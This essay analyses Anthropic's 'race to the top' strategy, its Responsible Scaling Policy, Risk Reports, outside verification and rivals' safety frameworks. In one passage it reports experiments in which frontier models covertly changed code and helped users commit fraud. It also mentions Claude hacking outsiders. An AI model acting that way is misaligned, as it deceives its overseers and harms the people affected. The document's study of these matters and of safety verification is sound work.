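# Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy and its dependence on outside verification

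## Background: safety frameworks and the people who check them

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees. It makes Claude, a family of models that people use for conversation, programming and, increasingly, research. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its newest models put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. Its main competitors are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. All three are frontier AI companies, meaning they train models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic's leaders think such models could cause catastrophes but build them anyway, partly because they believe a company that builds frontier AI responsibly and stays commercially competitive can raise safety standards at its competitors.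 Anthropic calls this a "race to the top".

"Race to the top" reverses the more familiar "race to the bottom", in which competition pushes each company to do less safety work than it would otherwise choose. Safety work costs money in lost sales as well as salaries. A company that spends an extra month testing a model sells it a month later. Filters against misuse also turn away customers who meant no harm. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the cybersecurity filters on Fable 5.1 will keep blocking some benign requests. A rival that skips the extra month and loosens its filters picks up those customers, and their money helps pay for its next model. Every company might prefer that all of them be careful, and still not want to be the only careful one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that if one developer paused and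 the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but adds that this has not happened yet.

### What a safety framework is

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it will then apply. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish such a framework, and no law required it to.

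Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the reasoning behind the RSP six weeks later at a summit in Britain. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he argued that the general improvement of AI is predictable but that nobody can say when a model will gain a particular skill, such as the ability to help build a biological weapon. He compared this to a car industry in which any new car might spontaneously gain a rocket boost. A fixed list of safety rules suits such a product poorly, so the RSP makes conditional promises. If a model shows certain dangerous capabilities, Anthropic will not deploy it or train more powerful ones until certain safeguards are in place.

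Anthropic limited the policy to catastrophes, by which it meant thousands of deaths, say, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. It then sorted capabilities and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), borrowing loosely from the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. This is how the levels stood in 2023:

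| Level | What the model can do | Safeguards for holding the model | Safeguards for its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could lead to catastrophe (a chess program, for example) | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous capabilities, too unreliable to be useful in practice | Security against opportunistic thieves; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Published test results, a usage policy, training to refuse harmful requests |
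| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows low-level autonomy | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to defeat | Automated detection of misuse; intensive attack by experts before release |
| ASL-4 | Left for later: Anthropic promised a definition before it trained an ASL-3 model | | |

There are two columns of safeguards because a model can be dangerous even if it has no customers. Someone who steals its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it without any filters.

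A model reaches ASL-3 for chemical and biological weapons, for example, if access to it would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophic attack, compared with what search engines and textbooks already offer. Anthropic said it left other companies' language models out of that comparison to avoid a "race to the bottom". If they were included, each company could point to a competitor's dangerous model and argue that its own added nothing. A model that has the knowledge but refuses to share it still qualifies, because a thief could almost certainly train the refusals away for less than 1% of what the model cost to train.

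Anthropic must then put two sets of safeguards in place. It must secure the weights well enough that criminal or terrorist groups are unlikely to get them, and that a state could do so only at significant expense. Before release, world-class experts must also try and fail to get weapons information out of the model with all its defences switched on. Anthropic expected this testing, known as red-teaming, to take at least many dozens of hours for each subject. Automated filters called classifiers also screen users' questions and the model's answers.

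To detect when a model had crossed the line, Anthropic promised to run tests every three months, and also after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power behind a model, adjusted for better training methods. It aimed to design the tests to give a warning about a sixfold increase in effective compute before a model became dangerous. Because a fourfold increase is smaller than a sixfold one, a model should not be able to pass both the warning line and the danger line between tests. If a test gave a warning and the next level's safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, the company called this perhaps the most notable part of the policy. The commitment to pause was unilateral, so it applied whatever competitors did, though the policy allowed for loosening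 in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless development of AI.

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not determined that the model needed the stricter safeguards, but by then its rules also required them for any model that it could not yet show to be sufficiently far below the threshold. Whether a model has reached a threshold has remained hard to determine. Anthropic (2026) later described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high. The company has since rewritten much of the RSP, including the pause and the levels above ASL-3, and version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026.

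### System cards and Risk Reports

The RSP is a document about intentions. Anthropic publishes what it found, and what it actually did, mostly in two other places.

A system card accompanies a new model and reports the results of tests done before its release. The September 2026 card covers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5.1 has the looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organizations get direct access to it. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon. The card also covers hacking ability, the automation of AI research, and how the model handles harmful requests.

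Risk Reports are newer and wider in scope. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in February 2026, and the RSP now calls for one every three to six months. Each covers all the models that Anthropic offers to the public on a given date, plus any internal models that pose significantly greater risks in certain areas than those in earlier reports. Anthropic has to describe the specific ways its models might cause a catastrophe, the evidence on what they can do and tend to do, and the safeguards in place. It then has to estimate the remaining risk and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund identify the overall risk assessment and the reasons for going ahead as what Risk Reports add to system cards.

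Anthropic writes both documents itself. It can also redact the public version of a Risk Report, for example to comply with the law or to protect trade secrets, public safety or someone's privacy. It must disclose that each redaction exists.

### Policy, practice and risk

A company's safety policy, its practice, and the remaining risk are separate matters. If, for example, the policy requires a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, the question about practice is whether the filter is running on all the traffic it should cover. The question about risk is whether misuse happens anyway. Neither the policy nor the practice settles that, because a filter that runs perfectly can still miss a request worded in a way its designers didn't anticipate, and a filter can be off for months without harm if nobody attempts misuse.

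Something close to the second case happened at Anthropic, which disclosed it in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company first deployed models with blocking classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the usual records did not show what the classifiers would have caught.

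Someone who read the whole RSP in January 2026 would have learned that Anthropic had committed to ASL-3 safeguards, but could not have learned about the setting. The February Risk Report would not have helped either, because Anthropic published it while the gap was still open and had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk.

To answer the third question, whether anyone had misused the models, Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts. It ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people had sent in the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. As far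 as Anthropic could tell, very little had come of the failure in its practice, but it still raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", citing "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

The three questions also require different evidence. Anyone can check a policy by reading it. Checking practice requires seeing settings and logs, or talking to people who have seen them. Assessing risk requires all of that, plus some knowledge of what users attempted and what the model would have told them.

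### Who does the checking

In outside verification, people who do not work for a company check whether its practice matches its stated policy. Several kinds of people monitor frontier AI companies, including some insiders, and their access to information varies considerably.

Outside critics are journalists, researchers and advocacy groups without privileged access, so they work mostly from what companies publish. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz went through Anthropic's 186-page August 2026 report claim by claim, accepting some arguments and rejecting others. He noted that several claims were "hard to evaluate as an outsider".

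Some evaluators get access to non-public material. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, used such material from Anthropic to review one section of the February Risk Report.

Governments have set up technical institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, that study frontier models but do not regulate them. Robert Kirk, a researcher at the UK institute, worked on experiments with Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, a team that included two Anthropic employees. They gave frontier models simulated high-stakes jobs and recorded cases of models covertly changing code and helping users commit fraud.

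Regulators can demand information that others who check safety frameworks have to ask for. California's SB 53 requires frontier AI companies to publish a safety framework and, as Williams and Freund note, to report on catastrophic risk every quarter. Those reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

Inside Anthropic, at least 200 employees receive each Risk Report unredacted. Under the RSP, an employee who suspects that the company is not following the policy can report it, anonymously if they prefer. The complaint can go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, or to an executive who does not answer to that officer. If it concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

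## What the race-to-the-top theory claims

The argument for the race to the top is spread across policy announcements, speeches and a long reply to a critic on X. Anthropic has never published it as a single, worked-out case, and the reasons given for why the company has to be at the frontier have varied over the years.

### How Anthropic has stated it

*Core views on AI safety* (2023), an early public account of Anthropic's strategy, does not use the phrase "race to the top". It bases the case for building frontier AI on safety research. Some dangers might arise only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One example is Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. Anthropic also expected that if large models were very dangerous, nobody could show this convincingly without experimenting on them.

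That document describes competitors mostly as a hazard. Anthropic warned that fast progress could set off races in which companies or countries deploy untrustworthy systems. It said it generally did not publish its research on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up the field. It had trained the first Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and started deploying it only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. One sentence comes close to the later theory, saying that other developers might have a reason to invest in safety research if it also makes models more valuable to people.

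The document also contains a promise that the later theory depends on. Anthropic planned to make "externally legible commitments" to go past a certain capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards. It also planned to let an independent organization evaluate the capabilities and safety of its models. Anthropic planned for this outside checking before it had said much about influencing rivals.

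In his summit remarks in November 2023, Amodei said he wanted a "race to the top" in frameworks like the RSP, with companies and countries building on each other's ideas. Governments would take the best parts and turn them into testing and auditing regimes. He called RSPs a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. He also advised other companies on writing one. He had spent 10–20% of his time on the RSP for three months, and Anthropic had written its requirements into product plans, so that a missed safety deadline could delay training or a launch. He cited Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel of outside experts with no financial stake in the company, as sources of accountability. He expected stronger forms of accountability to become necessary as the risks grew.

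In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, held in March 2025, Amodei described the four years since he left OpenAI as almost a "side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building AI. He said Anthropic had funded a team on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, for about four years while the work had no commercial value. Just before ChatGPT came out, it had delayed the first Claude by roughly six months, partly to avoid starting a race. He added that other companies had adopted policies like the RSP within months, and that Anthropic's commitments had "held up pretty well" so far, "fingers crossed".

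Anthropic gave its fullest statement of the theory in February 2026, when it announced version 3.0 of the RSP and explained the original policy's "theory of change", the four ways it had hoped the policy would affect the world. The race to the top was one of them. The RSP was also supposed to work as a "forcing function" inside the company, making safeguards a condition of launching a model so that busy teams would treat them as urgent. The capability thresholds were supposed to create agreement about risk. When a model crossed one, Anthropic would add its own safeguards and take the evidence to other companies and governments. Finally, Anthropic hoped that by the time the most demanding safeguards were needed, governments would see the danger and help with them, since no company could manage them alone.

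Anthropic judged its own theory a mixed success. It counted the forcing function as a success and credited the RSP with encouraging other companies to adopt somewhat similar standards and with informing early AI laws. The thresholds had done much less to create agreement, because a company unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold has a weak case to make to others. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic hoped.

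### The exchange with Nathan Calvin

Amodei restated the theory in October 2026, under attack. Somebody had leaked a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. The head of its federal affairs team defended the draft in a post that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, judged to have missed what was centrally wrong with it. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, was not satisfied either. He listed nine things that made him wonder what kind of company Anthropic was. Amodei answered on October 21. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sets out the complaints and summarizes the answers:

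| Calvin's complaint | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has an in-house team designing custom chips | Ordinary business |
| It has made deals for $500 billion in computing power | Ordinary business |
| Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks | Ordinary business |
| It spends massive computing power on speeding up AI research | Ordinary business |
| RSP 3.0 abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop | Necessary flexibility |
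| It created a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside the RSP, with nothing binding on models used inside the company | Necessary flexibility |
| It told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration | Anthropic could have handled this better |
| It commented that "you can't do safety from second place" after a White House accord on AI | Anthropic could have handled this better |
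| Its draft bill would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a model | Anthropic could have handled this better |

Amodei took responsibility for the last three. Mowshowitz understood him to mean that some rate of error is acceptable, since a company that never made such mistakes would be too cautious. He also wrote that something would be wrong if people did not harshly criticize a company of Anthropic's size almost every day, and that the public benefits from having people whose job is to scrutinize frontier AI companies.

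Then he offered a list of his own, of nine things Anthropic had done in the same year that made AI safer and cost it commercially. It had:

- played a key role in California's SB 53 and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed;
- put very strict biological safeguards on its models;
- held back its Mythos models;
- published a policy essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*;
- clashed with the US Department of War;
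- supported export controls;
- refused to sell to companies based in China;
- published long reports and system cards;
- given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

The Mythos delay is the clearest example of a competitive sacrifice. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic first had the models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when stronger safeguards against hacking were ready. Until then, it gave access only to a few partners who were defending against cyberattacks. Amodei thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting.

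Amodei compared the two lists and thought his far outweighed Calvin's. But he also wrote that a good fraction of what Calvin criticized followed from Anthropic's basic strategy. This seems to me the more important reply, because it shifts the argument to whether being at the frontier makes competitors safer. Anthropic needs custom chips and $500 billion in computing deals to stay there. These are a necessary downside of the strategy if Anthropic's presence does make competitors safer, but otherwise they mostly make the race faster.

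Outsiders can confirm that most of the items on Amodei's list happened, since the law passed, the essay exists and Mythos came out in June. It is much harder for them to confirm what Anthropic gave up or why it acted. Amodei himself pointed out that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for every item. Mowshowitz does not believe in any "nefarious schemes", but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations, some of them not obvious to the public, compelled Anthropic to act. It is hard for outsiders to confirm even that the biological safeguards are in place, as shown by the filters that were off on contractor platforms for eleven months.

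### The theory as five premises

Taken together, Anthropic's statements amount to an argument with five premises:

1. The leading company adopts costly safeguards.
2. It keeps them.
3. Customers, staff, governments or the public can tell that it does.
4. They reward the company for this, or press its rivals to do the same.
5. The rivals match the practice, and not only its appearance.

The safeguards have to be burdensome, because companies will adopt easy ones without any race. The leader also has to keep them, because rivals take time to respond. If the leader drops a safeguard in its first bad quarter, rivals learn that they can wait instead of following. RSP 3.0 made this premise harder to defend by dropping the commitment to pause unilaterally.

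Anthropic has said least about whether outsiders can tell if it follows its own policies. In the February 2026 account, Anthropic wrote that it had hoped "announcing our RSP" would encourage other companies to introduce similar policies. An announcement is enough to start a race in policies, but competitors and customers can't tell from it whether Anthropic does what its policy says.

Holden Karnofsky has changed his mind about how a race to the top improves companies' behavior. He worked with METR on the basic idea of RSPs in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the development of version 3.0 of its RSP. Writing for himself and not for the company, he described moving away from a picture in which companies compete over the text of their policies and the text then makes them behave better. In his newer picture, companies adopt policies, some go on to do good things because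 they employ people who really care, and then every company competes to match the visible parts of those good things.

I think this is more realistic, and it also shows where the last premise can fail. If rivals match what is visible, their response depends on what somebody has made visible. A rival can answer a careful Risk Report with an equally long document that has much less work behind it. Karnofsky accepts that nothing in the RSP's text forces such reports to be good.

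Even if all five premises hold, they imply only that safety will improve. Steven Adler's *Don't rely on a race to the top* (2025) distinguishes creating pressure to be safer from making sure that nobody acts unsafely. Adler calls the second the "adoption problem": every relevant developer has to adopt safe enough practices, and a single one that does not could cause a disaster. He credits Anthropic with not claiming, as far as he knows, that a race to the top is sufficient. He thinks regulation is needed too.

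### Whether the leader has to be at the frontier

The five premises don't specify how good the leader's models have to be. Amodei added that point in his reply to Calvin, where he wrote that the forces behind the strategy are "hugely more effective" when a company is at the frontier. He called this a lesson he had learned repeatedly. Constantin reports him as saying that the strategy only works at the frontier, which is a stronger claim than the one he wrote. The comment about second place, which Amodei conceded Anthropic could have handled better, makes an even stronger claim.

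There is a decent case for the weaker version. OpenAI can't learn what a safeguard would cost on ChatGPT from seeing it on a model that few people buy. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, makes a similar point. He argues that if Anthropic gave business needs almost no weight next to reducing risk, it would stop being competitive, and its practices would not suit other developers anyway. He also thinks that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long and mostly hostile critique, CA23 (2026) still grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

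In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives a broader defence of taking part in AI development at all. He argues that the chance of disaster is not fixed. Many organizations can now build powerful AI, he says, so a lot depends on which safeguards they install, how carefully they train a model, and whether they are willing to hold one back. This is a good argument against leaving the field to others, but it does not show that Anthropic must be ahead. A company with the third-best model can also run good filters and publish its methods, and might have most of the same influence.

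The sharpest objection to the frontier premise comes from Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic employee. Zarkesh joined in October 2024, worked on training Claude to use computers, later led an internal research infrastructure team, and left in the late summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that the problem starts with the sincerity of the company's leaders, which the letter does not question. If people believe Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, keeping it ahead seems altruistic, and compromising on safety to do so becomes easier to justify. Zarkesh was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that might make Anthropic fall behind.

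Zarkesh thinks this explains how the strategy has changed. At first Anthropic was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Then it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, which fits the caution of the 2023 document. Later it came to think it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The letter cites two examples of safety policies that Anthropic dropped under competitive pressure: it ended its unilateral pause commitment, and it reversed a decision to stop offering "zero data retention", an arrangement under which it does not store a customer's conversations.

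Amodei's best evidence against this is the Mythos delay, in which Anthropic gave up part of a lead. Zarkesh concedes more, crediting Anthropic with bringing in outside evaluators, postponing its next big training run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. So the two agree that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices for safety, but disagree about whether it does so often enough. Outsiders can't settle this from the public record, because they can't see which sacrifices Anthropic considered and rejected because they would have meant losing the lead.

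A short lead makes the temptation stronger. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. CA23 expects that Anthropic will end up with less than a month's lead to use for safety. If the lead is only a few weeks, an extra month of testing can erase it, so the company always has a reason to skip that testing. The frontier premise therefore makes it harder for the leader to keep its safeguards and more important that someone checks whether it does.

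Zarkesh's second objection is that Anthropic has an incentive to stay pessimistic about its competitors. It justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it does not trust others to lead, and this justification weakens the more charitably it sees OpenAI. That pessimism may reduce its influence. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) quotes another line of the letter, to the effect that once you have alienated people, "it is difficult to lead them by example".

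Anthropic does not always go first. In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' perplexity losses, a measure of how well they predict text, as a possible basis for agreeing on a slower pace. Zarkesh says these figures are among the most closely guarded information at frontier companies and calls the release a "true olive branch", but accepts that OpenAI may also think a limit based on perplexity would suit it commercially. If a rival makes a sacrifice like this and Anthropic's leaders treat it as a manoeuvre, the race to the top loses a participant. Zarkesh does not think outside evaluators alone can fix this, because any agreement to slow down will leave room for judgment calls, and each company will have to trust that the others are trying to keep to the spirit of the agreement.

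I find the objection about incentives stronger than the one about alienation. A competitor can dislike Anthropic and still copy a filter that works. But a company that thinks the world is safer when it is winning will tend to find reasons to keep winning, and will have trouble noticing when those reasons are poor.

### How one company's safeguards could change another's

Amodei has said that regulation, people's preferences about where to work and, sometimes, customers' views push rivals to follow. Other statements from Anthropic add embarrassment and proof that a safeguard is feasible. These five forces differ a lot in how much outsiders have to see for them to work.

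Showing that a safeguard is feasible requires the least outside verification. Before anyone had run strict weapons filters on a popular model, a company could plausibly say that they would be too slow, too expensive or too annoying to customers. Anthropic now says it put its ASL-3 safeguards in place "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". To learn from this example, a competitor has to know roughly how the filters work, what they cost, and that Anthropic still has customers. It can learn some of this from published research and the market, and the rest by building and testing a filter. It does not have to know whether Anthropic runs its own filters everywhere it promised to. The gap on the contractor platforms was a compliance failure, but it gave competitors no reason to think that such filters don't work.

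Anthropic still has to be somewhat honest. If it had quietly switched off the filters for its biggest customers, its sales would not show whether a company can afford to run them. But a competitor that tried to copy the filters would soon find out what they cost, without an auditor's help.

This channel is weak because it removes a company's excuse for not adopting a safeguard but gives it no motive to adopt one. It is also limited to what one company can manage. The research organization RAND describes a level of security meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable hackers in the world. Anthropic quotes RAND's view that this is "currently not possible", which means no company can yet lead by example by reaching that level.

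Laws can also give companies the motive, and lawmakers rely on the same proof. Karnofsky's impression from policy discussions is that officials care enormously about whether a safety practice is feasible without unduly slowing the industry, so it is much easier to require something that companies already do. Anthropic says it wants its approach to risk governance to be "exportable", and it points to California, New York and the European Union, which have started to require companies to write and publish safety frameworks. Lawmakers have to see that a practice exists and that companies can follow it and stay in business. Knowing that Anthropic follows it every day would help, but they don't need to know that. A legislature that can't tell whether a practice is real may end up requiring companies to describe it, which is easier than requiring them to do it. So far the laws have mostly required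 companies to publish a framework. Karnofsky does not think regulation has come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or pauses.

This channel also depends on outsiders seeing what a company asks lawmakers for, because a company with influence over safety laws can use it to weaken them or to hurt competitors. Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, accused Amodei of the latter in August 2025, when a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that he was lobbying for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, and that this was "not a 'race to the top'". Nvidia has an interest in the dispute because Anthropic supports limits on where Nvidia can sell its chips. Calvin's complaint about the draft bill is closer to an accusation of weakening safety laws, and he could make it in detail only because somebody leaked the text.

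Customers can push companies in the right direction, but they are harder to rely on. In Adler's account, customers get upset when a model is unreliable, the chief executive promises fixes on a Sunday, and competitors feel pressure to fix the same problem. This works because customers notice the problem themselves. Ordinary customers don't notice that a model would refuse to help with a biological weapon, but they do notice when its filter mistakenly blocks a harmless biology question. Amodei told Calvin that biologists joke about how strict Anthropic's filters are, and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against the company. For catastrophic risks, then, customers may well reward the company with the weaker safeguard unless someone they trust tells them what the stronger one is for and that it works.

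Recruitment has a similar problem, although the people involved are better informed. Researchers who care about safety can choose where to work, and companies compete hard for them. Zarkesh joined Anthropic largely because they believed its people understood the risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. Applicants have to judge this mainly from reputation. Employees learn much more, and what Zarkesh learned eventually led them to leave. But employees can misjudge their company too. Zarkesh recognized the extent of their own motivated reasoning only after leaving, through hundreds of conversations with people at other companies, in AI safety and in the media. Recruitment can reward real safety only if potential applicants get reliable information about a company's practices and employees feel free to believe bad news about their own employer.

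Embarrassment depends on checking more than the other mechanisms do. In Karnofsky's account, RSPs can work even if their commitments are breakable, as long as a company would find it embarrassing to fall short of a standard it has publicly tied to safety and will work to avoid this. Much of the effect happens inside the company, where everyone knows that the goal is public and that the leadership backs it, so anyone who endangers it meets resistance. After Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, Karnofsky often heard colleagues object to a proposed change because they would have to explain it in the next update. He also sees this as a reason to expect that public goals can work without a threat to stop training.

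I believe him about the meetings. But the objection those colleagues raised has force only if somebody will read the update and could discover any omissions. A manager who is sure nobody outside will learn of a missed target can still worry about a performance review, but that is a weaker fear because the company decides what goes into the review.

Karnofsky argues that if several companies publish Risk Reports and plans for reducing risk, outside observers can compare the documents, and a company with a poor one will feel pressure to improve it. He adds that the amount of pressure depends on how worried people are about AI in general. Comparison should reveal problems that a careful reader can see in the documents, such as thin evidence or a danger that one company discusses and another ignores. But it will not reveal a failure that the company itself has missed, such as the gap on the contractor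 platforms, which Anthropic had not noticed when it wrote its first Risk Report.

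## Whether competitors have followed

Eleven other companies have published safety frameworks since Anthropic released the RSP in September 2023, and Anthropic often cites this as evidence that a race to the top can work. OpenAI was first, publishing a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the South Korean and British governments, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies signed later. Meta published its framework about a week before the Paris summit, 17 months after Anthropic. Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's company xAI published theirs the same month, though xAI's was a draft.

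Since then the spread has mostly stopped. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, including Anthropic. A year later Williams and Freund also counted twelve. After the Paris summit Anthropic welcomed commitments from "over 16 frontier AI companies", but some of those companies had promised a framework and not written one. Eight of the twenty signatories missed the deadline or met it with something other than a frontier safety framework. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two were IBM, which had summarized its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on devices.

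### What rivals copied

The frameworks closely resemble the RSP, setting thresholds for a few dangerous capabilities and tying safeguards to them. OpenAI's first version rated models from "low" to "critical" in areas such as hacking and biological weapons, and OpenAI promised not to release a model that still rated above "medium" after safeguards were applied. Google DeepMind called its thresholds "critical capability levels". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a later edition of the same survey, describes the shared parts as evaluations for severe risks, information security, safeguards on use, and accountability practices. Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

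At least one rival also copied, or independently arrived at, an expensive safeguard. In July 2025, two months after Anthropic switched on its biological-weapons filters, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser by itself, and treated it as "high" capability in biology. OpenAI's system card describes two layers of automated monitoring. A fast classifier picks out text about biology, and a second model judges whether the answer would be dangerous. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm, but acted as a precaution. Anthropic gave similar reasoning for Opus 4.

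Rivals have been slower to copy the parts of a framework that constrain the company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), which grades nine AI companies, found that xAI had thresholds but no procedure connecting a breach to a release decision. OpenAI's leaders could override its internal Safety Advisory Group. The reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, apart from the executives, had the power to halt a deployment. Williams and Freund noted in early 2026 that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in the structured way that Anthropic does in its Risk Reports.

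A company that copied the best existing framework would still have a weak one. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. It calculated that a company adopting the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 52%. A race to the top would end at roughly that level if every company matched its rivals' best practices and none developed new ones. Almost no company had set a numerical limit on the risk it would accept, so rivals had few examples to copy.

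### Scores for policy and scores for practice

Stelling and colleagues scored documents, while the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, tries to score behaviour as well. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026, from public material and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company on an absolute scale in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The "safety frameworks" area is mainly about policy, while "risk assessment" is about practice, since it covers the tests a company has run and the outsiders it has let test its models.

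| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks (policy) | Risk assessment (practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Anthropic has the best overall grade and leads in five of the six areas. The exception is risk assessment, where the top three companies all got a C+ but OpenAI came out slightly ahead because its tests were broader and its outside testers more varied. Anthropic is two grade steps ahead of Google DeepMind on policy but level with it on practice. This could mean the race to the top is working, since rivals seem to have caught up in practice even where their policy documents are worse. It could also mean that Anthropic's better document has not led to much better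 testing.

The practice grade is seriously limited because the reviewers could grade only what companies had published or put in the survey. For example, Anthropic disclosed the missing filters on its contractor platforms in August, two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence, so the reviewers could not mark it down for them. Nor could they mark down OpenAI or Google for any similar failure that nobody outside has heard about. The panel is also not neutral about the industry. One of its seven members founded Encode, the group where Nathan Calvin works. That might make the grades harsh, but it seems unlikely to favour Anthropic.

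The trend also counts against the theory, because most grades should be rising if companies are racing to the top. Of the eight companies with grades from the previous edition, in winter 2025, only Meta got a higher grade this time. OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek got lower grades, and the other three stayed the same. The institute added two indicators between the editions, on safety incidents and military use, so part of the decline may come from the change in what it measured.

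Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran into the same limitation in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored sixteen companies on whether their public disclosures showed that they had kept eight promises that AI companies began making to the Biden administration in July 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On the promise to protect model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

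A company that scores zero there may still have excellent security and say nothing about it, perhaps for good reasons. But a competitor deciding how much to spend on security can't see undisclosed practices any more than the researchers can, so it can't match them or be embarrassed by falling short of them.

### How much of this was Anthropic's doing

Other companies published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, but Anthropic was not alone in asking for them. METR had worked out the general idea and began promoting it publicly the same month Anthropic released the RSP. It still offers sample frameworks and, according to METR's *Published company policies*, direct help to any company that wants to write one. The British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and the Seoul summit later set a deadline for publishing frameworks.

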